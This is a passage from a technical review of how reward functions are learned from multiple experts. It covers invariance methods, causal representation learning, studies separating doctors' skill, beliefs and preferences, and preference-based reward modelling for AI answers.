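*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) fixes the two-cue example by also requiring the error to be the same in every condition. This requirement rules out the bad solution, whose errors are 0.15 and 0.17, and keeps the correct one, whose error is 0.18 for both surgeons. The sum of the two habits would still pass, because it predicts the verdict equally well for the day-clinic and emergency surgeons. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to penalties on unequal errors and to several other alternatives to IRM. Requiring equal errors can also exclude a correct predictor if one surgeon's steps are harder to judge.

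Recent work still depends on having varied conditions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the guarantee that IRM recovers the causal features, but assumes "sufficient environment diversity", which a hospital with three surgeons cannot take for granted. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) proves that its method finds the invariant features as the number of conditions grows without limit. For a fixed number, its guarantee covers only invariance across those conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, says invariant training can fail because there are too few conditions, because the groupings don't expose the mechanism, or because the features are invariant but uninformative.

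More conditions would not resolve every ambiguity. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), adding variables to the direct causes leaves the prediction invariant, provided the target doesn't affect those variables. The direct causes are only the smallest invariant set, and then only if the environments meet two separate conditions. For example, a patient's age may influence inflammation without directly influencing the verdict, yet inflammation and age together would pass the invariance test. Including age would not harm prediction, but passing the test would not show that surgeons care about age. The same paper finds that increasing the number of candidate variables makes estimation harder only by a logarithmic term. The hospital can therefore measure many named features, but measuring more of them cannot make up for having similar surgeons.

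### Recovering latent variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover latent variables, and the causal links between them, from raw recordings. If it worked on the archive, it might recover inflammation and tissue stiffness from video even though nobody had written them down. In some linear models, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough, but a change of surgeon is not a perfect intervention. Squires and colleagues (2023) also obtained a result for soft interventions on one variable at a time, according to Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. In that linear model, each recovered variable may still be mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

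Ng and colleagues allow conditions more like a change of surgeon. An intervention may be soft and may affect several latent variables at once, and the learner needn't know which ones. In return, the method needs many conditions. Let *n* be the number of latent variables and *k* the number that affect no other latent variable. Draw an undirected graph that links each cause to its effect and any two causes that share an effect, and let *m* be its number of links and *t* its number of triangles. To recover the whole causal diagram, their theorem needs at least

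3*n* + 3*m* + *t* − 2*k* + 1

conditions. An earlier method that recovers only the undirected graph needs at least 2*n* + *m* + 1.

| Latent variables | Conditions for the undirected graph | Conditions for the full diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammation → stiffness | 6 | 8 |
| Inflammation → stiffness → tendency to bleed | 9 | 14 |

Three surgeons are too few even with only two latent variables. The hospital could create more conditions by combining surgeons with sites, patient groups and time periods, but these would count only if they changed the latent mechanisms in sufficiently different ways. With eight such conditions, the recovered "stiffness" could still mix stiffness and inflammation.

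These counts are what this proof requires, and a method with stronger assumptions may need fewer conditions. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and effects that are not linear in every condition. It also assumes that the recording determines the latent variables, at least in principle. Stiffness might be visible in how tissue moves, but if frailty leaves no trace in the recording, adding more surgeons cannot reveal it. Ng and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data with three latent variables.

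Predicting a new condition is sometimes easier than recovering the causal diagram. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies when two models that agree on all the observed conditions must also agree on a new one. In general they don't have to, so two models could fit every surgeon in the archive and make different predictions about the next. Whether they must agree depends on the log ratio of each latent state's probability in one condition to its probability in a reference condition.

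Suppose the archive covers day-clinic patients with old instruments, emergency patients with old instruments, and day-clinic patients with new instruments. If the effects of the patients and the instruments add up on this logarithmic scale, these three combinations determine what recordings of emergency patients with new instruments would look like. Three conditions can therefore be enough if someone knows how they differ, but three surgeons who differ in unknown ways don't provide this structure. The hospital can't test whether the effects add up without the fourth combination, so it would have to justify that assumption some other way.

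### Choosing the penalty without seeing the target

Even with suitable conditions, the learner has to choose λ. In the two-cue example, reliance on the starting side rises steadily as λ increases, so the best value for the new surgeon is zero. The learner cannot tell this from the first two surgeons' recordings.

In their original experiment with coloured digits, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test conditions. They therefore used the test condition, in which the relation between colour and label reverses, to choose the model as well as to evaluate it. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random choices of settings. The penalised networks generally did much better than the ordinary ones in the test condition, but choosing the settings from the training conditions alone would have selected a network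 that did noticeably worse there than always predicting zero.

DomainBed, a 2020 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, raised the same problem for image classification more broadly. Kamath and colleagues report that it found ordinary training, with current networks and data augmentation, performed as well on new conditions as the best specialised methods. It also found that the choice of λ was often critical to IRM's results.

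The reward-learning experiments have the same weakness, because Ovinnikov and colleagues describe no validation score separate from the final test. They also tried four strengths of their invariance penalty but only two for the competing method, which could explain their lead for some robots but not for others. If the two methods were equally good and the noise in their averages was equal and independent, the best of four strengths would beat the best of two by about 0.47 standard errors on average. For the cheetah with altered body mass, this is roughly 130 points, assuming that the reported spread is a standard deviation over five seeds. The invariance penalty led by only 89 points there. Its lead of over 3,300 points for the humanoid is too large to explain this way.

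A hospital could instead leave out one surgeon at a time, learn a reward from the others, and choose the λ that best predicts the missing surgeon's recordings. This doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it works badly with three surgeons. In the example with two habits, recordings from all three surgeons are enough to detect every misleading combination. Recordings from any two miss one combination, and its relation to good work reverses for the surgeon left out. All three trials would therefore fail at every λ, even though the full archive is enough to learn the right reward.

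A surgeon's recordings reflect personal habits as well as the goal. If the held-out score measures how well the reward predicts behaviour, a reward that includes habits the left-out surgeon happens to share with the others will therefore score higher. It would be better to choose λ on simulated operations with a known reward and realistic differences between surgeons, then fix it before analysing the archive. The group should also publish the results for every value of λ it tried, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

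## Whether doctors share an objective

Simulated experts share an objective because a programmer gave them one, but whether doctors share one is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from health economists, who have long tried to explain why doctors treat similar patients differently.

### An invariant policy in intensive care

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, tried out invariance across conditions on records of real doctors' decisions. Their method, invariant causal imitation learning (ICIL), looks for an invariant policy, whereas Ovinnikov and colleagues look for an invariant reward. It assumes that what the learner sees in condition *e* has the form

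xᵉ = q(s, ηᵉ).

The variable s contains the causes of the expert's action and is shared by all conditions, while ηᵉ is noise specific to each condition. The function q mixes the two without losing information, so a learner could in principle separate them. In an archive of operations, s might include inflammation and bleeding, and ηᵉ the colour of the drapes. A change of condition is an intervention on the noise. It must not alter the distribution of s, the way s responds to actions, or the policy π(a | s). Bica and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden confounders, which excludes cases like the doctors who respond to unrecorded blood pressure.

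ICIL trains one neural network to extract s from the recording and a separate network to extract the noise in each condition. The policy uses only s. During training, a classifier is trained to identify from s which condition a step came from, and the first network is trained to make this impossible. Other parts of the training make s independent of the noise and ensure that the two together predict the next observation. The learner cannot practise on patients, so a final penalty discourages actions that would probably lead to situations unlike the expert's. When Bica and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in a simulated pole-balancing task, performance fell most without the classifier-based part.

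In the surgical archive, inflammation is more common among the emergency surgeon's patients, so it helps the classifier tell the two surgeons apart. Training would therefore remove it from s, although both surgeons respond to it. The method's assumptions exclude this case by requiring s to have the same distribution everywhere, but surgeons with different case mixes are the ones a hospital group would want to compare.

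The intensive-care experiment used MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records. The decision was whether to put a patient on a mechanical ventilator, and the learner's input was the last four hours of 52 clinical measurements. Bica and colleagues formed three groups of 2,000 patients, two for training and one for testing. They then added 20 artificial variables to the records, which matched the doctor's decision with probability 0.1 in one training group, 0.2 in the other and 0.8 in the test group. These variables stand for something like an irrelevant illness that accompanies treatment more often at some hospitals. The table shows how often each learned policy agreed with the doctors in the test group.

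| Method | Agreement | Agreement with the IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the actions | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | – |

ICIL agreed with the doctors about six percentage points more often than the best of RCAL, ValueDICE and EDM, which are existing methods for imitation from recordings alone. The invariance penalty that Ovinnikov and colleagues use for rewards improved only one of the four other methods, by less than a percentage point.

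Plain copying's score of 78% is hard to reconcile with the published description of the noise. If the 20 variables were independent, a learner could match the doctors in over 99% of training cases by doing the opposite of what most of them indicated, but the same rule would be right less than 1% of the time in the test group. Plain copying does not penalize this rule, so the added variables may have been less informative than the description implies.

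A bigger limitation is that the conditions differed only in variables the researchers invented. The experiment did not compare hospitals or doctors, so it could not have revealed whether any two would treat the same patient differently. It shows that ICIL can ignore artificial, irrelevant variables when the doctors' policy is the same in every group by design.

An invariant policy is also a stronger assumption than an invariant reward. The bleeding-averse surgeon dissects quickly more often on robust tissue, which ICIL can accommodate only if s includes the fragility of the tissue. ICIL cannot accommodate two doctors who want the same thing but differ in skill, or in what they expect a treatment to achieve. Even if all doctors followed one policy, they might do so for different reasons, as the bleeding-averse and haste-averse surgeons do on fragile tissue.

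### Skill and preference among radiologists

Doctors treat similar patients differently. This counts against an invariant policy, but it counts against a shared objective only if the doctors weigh the outcomes differently. A doctor who is less skilled, or who expects less from a treatment, may have the same objective as colleagues and still act differently.

Suppose three radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia, and sort them into clear, doubtful and definite. If missing a case is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 4, the threshold is 20%.

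| Radiologist | Value of *c* | Chance of pneumonia in a doubtful image | Diagnosed | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 4 | 6% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Less skilled | 4 | 23% | 210 | 15 | 125 |
| Skilled, more afraid of missing a case | 19 | 6% | 196 | 4 | 100 |

The first two radiologists have the same objective. The second is less skilled and makes twice as many diagnoses, because more of the images that look doubtful to the second come from patients with pneumonia, so it makes sense to treat them all as positive. The third reads X-rays as well as the first but has a threshold of 5%. The second and third diagnose pneumonia at nearly the same rate but differ in how many cases they miss. If radiologists differed only in preference, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases.

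Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, use this reasoning to separate skill from preference. They studied American veterans' hospitals, where X-rays are assigned to radiologists almost at random. According to SIEPR, a Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, the data covered more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if a patient left without a diagnosis and turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. But the radiologists who diagnosed more also tended to miss more, as the less skilled one does in the table.

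Chan and colleagues' model attributes 39% of the variation in diagnoses to skill. It also estimates that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, which gives the less skilled ones a reason to diagnose more. However, they claim only that skill and preference may be "partially identified", so the data only narrow the range of possible values, and the estimates also depend on the model's assumptions. False alarms are especially hard to count, because diagnosed patients get treatment whether or not the diagnosis was correct. The estimates show that radiologists can behave differently while having the same aims, but they leave room for real differences in preference.

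In an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) attributed differences in doctors' imaging rates partly to how much their patients stood to benefit from a test and partly to how readily each doctor would test any given patient. According to Chan and colleagues, this approach assumes that doctors are equally skilled but have different thresholds. Under that assumption, the less skilled radiologist in the table would appear to fear missed cases more than the skilled one does.

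An IRL algorithm would make the same mistake if it assumed that every radiologist gets the same information from an image. A radiologist who reads X-rays poorly gets less information than the recording contains, whereas a surgeon who can feel the tissue gets more. A separate measure of each radiologist's accuracy would help, but adding variables to the archive would not.

### What doctors expect from a treatment

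Doctors with different beliefs can also appear to have different aims. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, asked why Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, spends nearly twice as much per patient in some regions as in others. They surveyed doctors and patients using vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. All doctors of the same type got the same cases, so case mix and unrecorded frailty can't easily explain why their answers differed.

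The survey received usable answers from 598 cardiologists, 967 primary care doctors and 2,882 patients. Two of the vignettes described people aged 75 and 85 with severe heart failure, who were already on the best available medication and had up to a 50% chance of dying within a year. Professional guidelines recommended discussing palliative care and advised against more intensive treatment. Even so, 62% of the cardiologists said they would usually recommend an implanted defibrillator for the 75-year-old, which the guidelines explicitly advised against.

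Cutler and colleagues call doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care. In the main sample of 985 doctors, 24% were cowboys and 37% were comforters, including 8% who were both. The table shows how well the survey answers account for differences in end-of-life spending across 74 regions.

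| Survey answers included | Variation in spending explained |
|---|---|
| Shares of cowboys and comforters | 36% |
| The same, plus how often doctors schedule follow-up visits | 62% |
| The same, plus patients' preferences | 66% |
| Patients' preferences alone | 20% |

If the cowboys were better at intensive treatment, their patients should do better. Cutler and colleagues checked this using the records of 560,392 heart attack patients. Spending was higher in regions with more cowboys, but survival was not detectably better. Money did not explain much either, and only 9% of doctors said they had responded to their practice's financial incentives. Doctors in practices of one or two were more likely to be cowboys than those in larger groups. Together, the financial, organisational and personal characteristics in the survey explained at most 16% of the variation between doctors.

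Cutler and colleagues attribute most of what remains to beliefs about how well treatments work. They estimate that if no doctors were cowboys, all were comforters and all followed the guidelines on follow-up visits, end-of-life spending in these regions would fall by 35%, spending after heart attacks by 12% and total spending by up to 12%.

In this study, "beliefs" means whatever the other factors leave unexplained. The calculation does not use any doctor's estimate of how likely a defibrillator is to help. This is a problem for the shared-objective assumption because a doctor who overestimates the benefit and a doctor who places exceptional value on a small chance of survival would give the same answer. The economic model behind the study assumes, rather than shows, that all doctors try to maximise their patients' health as they perceive it, subject to patients' wishes and practical constraints.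 Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys do not measure "deep" preferences.

Molitor (2018) found that cardiologists who move to a more or less aggressive region shift their practice towards the local norm. This suggests that their earlier style did not come from fixed personal aims. But a new hospital brings different colleagues, equipment and expectations, any of which could change what a doctor does.

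Patients' wishes also complicate the comparison. In the survey, 48% of patients leaned towards comfort at the end of life and 8% towards aggressive care. A doctor who respects those wishes will treat two clinically identical patients differently if they want different things, while pursuing the same objective for both. If the archive omits what patients wanted, a learner may wrongly infer that the doctor is inconsistent, or attribute regional differences in treatment to doctors when they come from patients' wishes.

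### Surgeons' technical skill

In surgery, skill also changes what happens after a decision. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery*, asked each of 20 Michigan surgeons to submit a video of a typical keyhole gastric bypass. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. The researchers compared the ratings with complication rates in a registry of 10,343 patients.

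| | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

Each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the researchers adjusted for differences in risk but did not assign patients at random. Still, the gap in complications is large, and it is hard to believe that the lowest-rated surgeons wanted more of them. The gap looks much more like a difference in dynamics than in aims. A learner that assumed the same dynamics for all 20 surgeons might mistake some surgeons' slowness for a preference.

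Estimating separate dynamics for each surgeon takes many operations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between complication rates of 14.5% and 5.2%, a researcher would need about 160 operations by each of two surgeons. Detecting a difference in a complication that occurs only in some situations would take more.

The ratings also suggest that surgeons recognise good technique in one another's work, since scores given by raters who had never met the patients predicted how those patients fared. This is evidence of a common standard for judging operations, but a surgeon may accept that standard and still give more weight to speed or caution when operating.

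### Doctors as instruments

Epidemiologists also use differences between doctors, but to learn which of two treatments works better. Doctors tend to give the two treatments to different kinds of patient, so Brookhart and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Short-Term Drug Effects Using a Physician-Specific Prescribing Preference as an Instrumental Variable*, proposed comparing patients by their doctor's prescribing habits instead of the treatment they received. They wanted to know whether a newer class of painkillers caused fewer gastrointestinal complications than older ones, and they used the kind of painkiller each doctor had last prescribed to another patient as a sign of that doctor's preference. A conventional comparison found almost no benefit from the newer drugs, while the comparison by doctors' habits found a benefit compatible with the results of randomised trials.

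The calculation is simple. Suppose a rota assigns emergency patients to two surgeons, which avoids the problem of doctors referring different patients to each. One surgeon uses keyhole surgery for 70% of patients and the other for 40%. Complications occur in 8% of the first surgeon's patients and 11% of the second's. The estimated effect of keyhole surgery is the difference in complications divided by the difference in treatment:

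(8% − 11%) / (70% − 40%) = −10 percentage points.

This estimate applies to patients whose treatment depends on which surgeon they get. It treats the change of surgeon as an intervention on the treatment, much as Ovinnikov and colleagues treat a change of expert as an intervention on the recordings. The method assumes that patients respond to an operation in the same way whichever surgeon performs it, but it doesn't assume that surgeons want the same thing. The calculation is the same whether the first surgeon prefers keyhole surgery because of training, belief or taste. If all surgeons had the same objective, skill, beliefs and information, they would use keyhole surgery equally often on comparable patients, and the method would have no variation to use. Its success in a study is therefore no evidence that doctors share an objective.

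Hernán and Robins (2006), in *Instruments for Causal Inference*, warned that the method relies on assumptions nobody can fully verify and that small violations can cause large errors. One assumption is that the surgeon affects the outcome only through the choice of operation. If the surgeon who favours keyhole surgery also has a steadier hand, which lowers the complication rate by one percentage point whichever operation the patient has, dividing by 0.3 turns this into an error of 3.3 points.

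A further assumption, monotonicity, matters more for whether doctors share aims. It requires that any patient who would get keyhole surgery from the surgeon who uses it less would also get it from the surgeon who uses it more. The radiologists in the earlier example violate the equivalent condition. The less skilled one makes 110 more diagnoses than the other but misses five more cases, so some patients with pneumonia would get a diagnosis only from the radiologist who diagnoses less. For these two, the formula would imply that every 100 extra diagnoses cause about 4.5 extra missed cases, which is absurd. Chan and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in skill can make studies of this kind highly misleading.

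Monotonicity is a limited form of agreement between doctors, in which they all rank patients in the same order of suitability and differ only in their threshold for treatment. Their reward functions would then be the same except for one number specific to each doctor. Swanson and colleagues (2015), in *Definition and Evaluation of the Monotonicity Condition for Preference-based Instruments*, tested this assumption by asking physicians how they would treat hypothetical candidates for antipsychotic drugs, and found answers that did not fit it. A model that gives each doctor a single threshold would therefore be too simple for these physicians, although we can't tell from the survey whether they disagreed about the value of the outcomes or about how likely each outcome was.

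### What recordings of surgery contain

The best-known recordings of robotic surgery avoid most of these complications because they contain no patients. In JIGSAWS, a 2014 data set, eight surgeons use the da Vinci surgical robot to tie knots, pass needles and suture on a bench-top model. Each performed every task about five times. The data include video from two cameras and the robot's movements. Two surgeons had more than 100 hours of experience with surgical robots, two had between 10 and 100, and four had less than 10.

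Li and Burdick (2017), in *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a reward function from these recordings. This is separate work from their paper on demonstrators with individual baseline rewards. Ordinary IRL has to recompute the best policy every time it adjusts the reward, which is slow when the situation consists of 38 continuous measurements of the robot's position and velocity. Li and Burdick avoid this by learning a single function f(s), defined as the reward of a situation plus the discounted value of continuing from it. The value of an action is then the average of f over the situations it may lead to, and the reward follows by subtraction:

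r(s) = f(s) − γ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′).

For any f, this formula gives a reward and a value function that are consistent with each other, so the algorithm only has to find the f that makes the recorded actions most probable. For each task, Li and Burdick trained on all the experts together and tested how well the result predicted the other operators' actions. The prediction errors were lower for intermediates than for novices, and Li and Burdick conclude that the method can be used to assess skill.

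The experiment assumes that the surgeons share a reward and doesn't test whether they do. Li and Burdick learned one reward per task and left multiple reward functions to future work. The prediction errors can't show whether the reward is shared, because intermediates might move more like experts whether or not they want the same things. The recordings also lack the variation that would reveal an objective. Everyone used the same robot on the same kind of model, and Li and Burdick computed the dynamics from physical laws, so the consequences of an action never changed. They reduced the ambiguity about the reward by assuming that it depends only on the situation, which rules out a dislike of haste itself. A bench-top model also doesn't bleed, so surgeons who care about bleeding to different degrees have no reason to act differently on it.

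A method that learns from rankings may be better suited to comparing what surgeons value. Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, studied a robot that uses an electrically heated tool to detach one piece of tissue from another. The learner sees pairs of imperfect attempts and is told which is better. It looks for a reward function under which the better attempt has the higher total, using

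P(attempt *j* is better than attempt *i*) = exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)),

where J is the total reward of an attempt. A robot can then train on the learned reward and outperform the attempts it came from.

In two simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded about 85% of the time in one task and almost 90% in the other. The policies trained this way also outperformed policies that copied the same number of perfect demonstrations. Karimi and colleagues then transferred the simulated policy to a real robot, which detached pieces of beef muscle in five of seven trials. In the other two, it stopped just short of the attachment point, apparently because the real tissue looked too different from the simulation.

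The experiment did not use any surgeon's objective. A deliberately poor motion planner produced the attempts, and Karimi and colleagues used their own formula to rank them by how close the tool came to an attachment point. They compared only attempts that began from the same arrangement of tissue, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one arrangement would not change any ranking. A reward learned this way therefore cannot be used to tell whether an operation on one patient went better than an operation on another.

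But rankings could help show whether surgeons share an objective. If several surgeons ranked the same pairs of recordings, differences in their own steadiness of hand or case mix could not explain their disagreements. Karimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which even untrained viewers judged surgical skill accurately from video, so collecting rankings may not take much of surgeons' time. They propose studying how well non-experts rank attempts and how much their errors affect the learned reward.

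More recent robots have performed larger parts of an operation without learning a reward. In *SRT-H*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by imitation to clip and cut the duct and artery during gallbladder removal, and it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders they tested. Imitation can work well for a defined procedure on similar specimens, but its success does not show whether the people who supplied the demonstrations had the same objective.

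Neither Li and Burdick nor Karimi and colleagues tested whether one reward function fits several surgeons operating on real patients. Bica and colleagues used real patients' records but learned a policy rather than a reward function. A direct test would have to measure surgeons' skill and beliefs separately from their aims, and the vignettes of Cutler and colleagues suggest a way to do this. A researcher could pause videos of real operations and ask surgeons whether they would dissect quickly at that point, and how much they think the chance of bleeding would rise if they did.

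Suppose every surgeon values speed at 1, bleeding is the only drawback, and all three surgeons in the table choose according to the maximum-entropy model.

| Surgeon | Added chance of bleeding, by own estimate | Chooses quick dissection | Implied cost of bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 55% | 4 |
| Second | 60% | 20% | 4 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 12 |

The surgeons' risk estimates show that the first and second share an objective and the third does not, although their choices alone would suggest that the second and third agree and the first wants something different. Videos with a range of risks would also let the researcher estimate the value of speed instead of assuming it. Comparing the second surgeon's risk estimate with that surgeon's complication record would show whether the surgeon is cautious because of a less steady hand or a mistaken belief about the risk.

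## Whether experts share an objective in driving, robotics and the rating of AI answers

Researchers who compare doctors' objectives rarely know how skilled each doctor is or what the doctor expected from a treatment. The comparison is easier in some other fields. Cameras can record thousands of drivers on the same stretch of road, a robotics laboratory can set every operator the same task, and anyone studying ratings of AI answers can change one sentence of an answer and keep the rest the same.

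### Drivers on the same road

Researchers have long fitted reward functions to individual drivers. According to *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022), Abbeel and Ng used IRL to learn five driving styles in a highway simulation. Kuderer and colleagues later used data from real highway driving and reproduced the different average acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of two users. These results show that personal rewards can capture differences between drivers, but they don't measure how much accuracy a shared reward would lose.

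Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared learning separate reward weights for each driver with learning a single set for everyone. They used recordings from a 640-metre section of US Highway 101. In their model, a driver considers about 30 possible paths for the next five seconds, each with its own target speed and lane, and chooses among them by the maximum-entropy rule. The reward is a weighted sum of speed, comfort, closeness to other cars, and the braking that the driver's move would force on others.

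The personal rewards predicted drivers' final positions significantly more accurately than the shared reward did. The shared reward still did better than standard models of car-following and lane-changing, so the drivers had much in common. Huang and colleagues gave collisions the same large penalty for every driver because this made the model more accurate than learning the penalty, so the model assumes that drivers share an aversion to crashing rather than inferring it from the data.

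The test probably exaggerates the advantage of personal rewards. Each car was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut this record into 50 five-second segments, so neighbouring segments must overlap by about four seconds. They trained on 35 segments chosen at random and tested on the other 15, so nearly every test segment overlaps with a training segment. A personal reward could do well by fitting the traffic around one car during one minute. A more convincing test would record the same drivers on two days and check whether a driver's weights from the first day predict their behaviour on the second better than other drivers' weights do. If the second day were wet, longer stopping distances would also provide the change in dynamics that helps to identify a reward.

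The cameras also can't show how quickly a driver reacts. Suppose two drivers have the same dislike of long gaps and the same dislike of crash risk, which falls exponentially with the time left in the gap after they react. One reacts half a second more slowly and so leaves a gap of 2 seconds instead of 1.5. Huang and colleagues measure the risk from the car in front as e⁻ʰ, where *h* is the gap in seconds, without allowing for reaction time. By this measure, the driver who reacts more slowly appears to dislike risk 65% more (e⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.65), although both drivers have the same objective.

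*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) goes further and fits new weights to every decision. The method simulates what else the driver could have done and scores each alternative by how closely its outcome resembles what happened. It then looks for weights on lane changes, following distance, speed and physical forces that reproduce those scores. Howard and colleagues let the weights vary to capture momentary lapses of judgement. In 115 scenes from German highways, the method was better than their earlier reward-based one at identifying which cars had influenced each other. However, it also models drivers' planning, which the earlier one did not, so the improvement may not come from the weights. Weights fitted to a single decision can't show whether a driver has a stable objective, let alone one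 that other drivers share.

### Robot operators with an assigned goal

In robotics, the researcher usually decides what the demonstrators should achieve. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the robomimic data sets. Some combine demonstrations from six people of varying skill, who steered a robot arm through the same tasks. The software can check whether an attempt succeeded, for example whether a can reached the right bin. The learner therefore has a measured label for good work, which the surgical archive lacks, although the label applies to the whole attempt and not to each step.

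Operators who accept the assigned goal may still have other aims. For example, one may hurry while another tries not to drop anything. The table gives a made-up example of how a time limit could distinguish differences in skill from differences in aims.

| Operator | Time at own pace | Drops at own pace | Drops with a 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10 seconds | 2% | 2% |
| Less skilled | 15 seconds | 4% | 12% |
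| Skilled and careful | 15 seconds | 0.5% | 2% |

A learner that saw only how long the operators took at their own pace would infer that the last two dislike speed equally. The time limit shows that one needs the extra time to avoid dropping the can, while the other chooses to take it. Such a limit is a hard intervention on the operators' pace, and a hospital could not safely impose one on surgeons.

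A habit, such as gripping the can from the left, needs a different test. The researcher could ask the operator to grip it from the right. If the operator then drops it more often, the habit reflects skill. If the results stay the same but the operator would give up part of a bonus to keep the old grip, the habit reflects a preference. Otherwise, the habit is style and doesn't belong in the objective.

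### Learning from comparisons

For AI answers, developers usually infer the objective from people's comparisons rather than from demonstrations. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks one, and the learner fits a reward model with the formula that Karimi and colleagues used for pairs of surgical attempts. Because the rater doesn't have to plan ahead, the reward is less ambiguous than with demonstrations. Rewards for answers to different prompts still can't be compared, but differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are identifiable if the data meet certain conditions.

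Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out those conditions by treating the prompt and the two answers as the treatment in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. No hidden variable may affect both which texts a rater sees and which answer the rater prefers, and every combination of texts must have some chance of occurring. The first condition fails when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and may like jargon more than other users do. A model trained without information about who is an expert may then predict that everyone likes jargon in answers to such questions.

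Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a data set in which people judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness and answers to provocative requests for harmlessness. An augmented version adds artificial judgements by the other standard. The researchers varied how often the standard matched the type of request. They gave the reward models the standard as an input, but not the type of request.

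When the type of request always matched the standard used to judge it in training, all the models scored just under 55% on mismatched pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Their training data contained no ordinary requests judged for harmlessness. Adding mismatched examples to the training data improved the results. So did giving the two standards shared features but separate scoring functions, and training those features not to indicate which standard applied. A hospital would face the same problem if one surgeon treated only emergency patients and another only day-clinic patients, because its archive would contain no case of either treating the other's kind of patient.

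Even raters who share an objective may not reveal how they weigh its parts. In another experiment, the reward was always one quarter truthfulness and three quarters following instructions. The reward model was tested on new pairs in which the two qualities were negatively correlated. It was correct on 64.5% of them when the qualities were uncorrelated in training, and on 57.8% when their correlation in training was 0.9. Their correlation in the full data set is 0.63.

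### What averaging over raters hides

Randomly assigning prompts to raters removes the confounding but leaves the disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as a rater's own aim. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, the paper shows that fitting one reward to all raters amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

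The result can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters are patients and 40% are doctors, and they compare three answers to a question about recovery from surgery. The patients like the plain answer best, then the technical one, then a list of research papers. The doctors like the technical answer best, then the list, then the plain one.

| Answer | Preferred to plain | Preferred to technical | Preferred to list | Average |
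|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Technical | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| List of papers | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted reward ranks the technical answer first and predicts that 58% of raters prefer it to the plain one, when only 40% do. If the researcher leaves the list of papers out of the comparisons, the plain answer ranks first. The choice between two answers therefore depends on a third that nobody ranks first. A developer might give the doctors' view extra weight deliberately, but here the extra weight results from which answers were compared.

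Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution can indicate hidden context, and the developer can then favour answers that no group of raters would find very bad. They do not establish when the estimated distribution will be accurate, partly because a 60–40 split between two answers may come from two groups with firm views or from one group that is unsure. Asking each rater to judge the same pair several times would help distinguish these cases.

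### Irrelevant features and a theorem about them

Raters may share an objective that the reward model misses because it relies on irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the information in a text into a causal part, z_c, which determines the rater's judgement, and a spurious part, z_n, such as length. The paper gives conditions under which a learned representation contains exactly the information in z_c, though perhaps in another form:

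- The text's representation combines z_c and z_n without losing information.
- A change of condition affects only the spurious part, and raters judge the causal part by the same standard in every condition.
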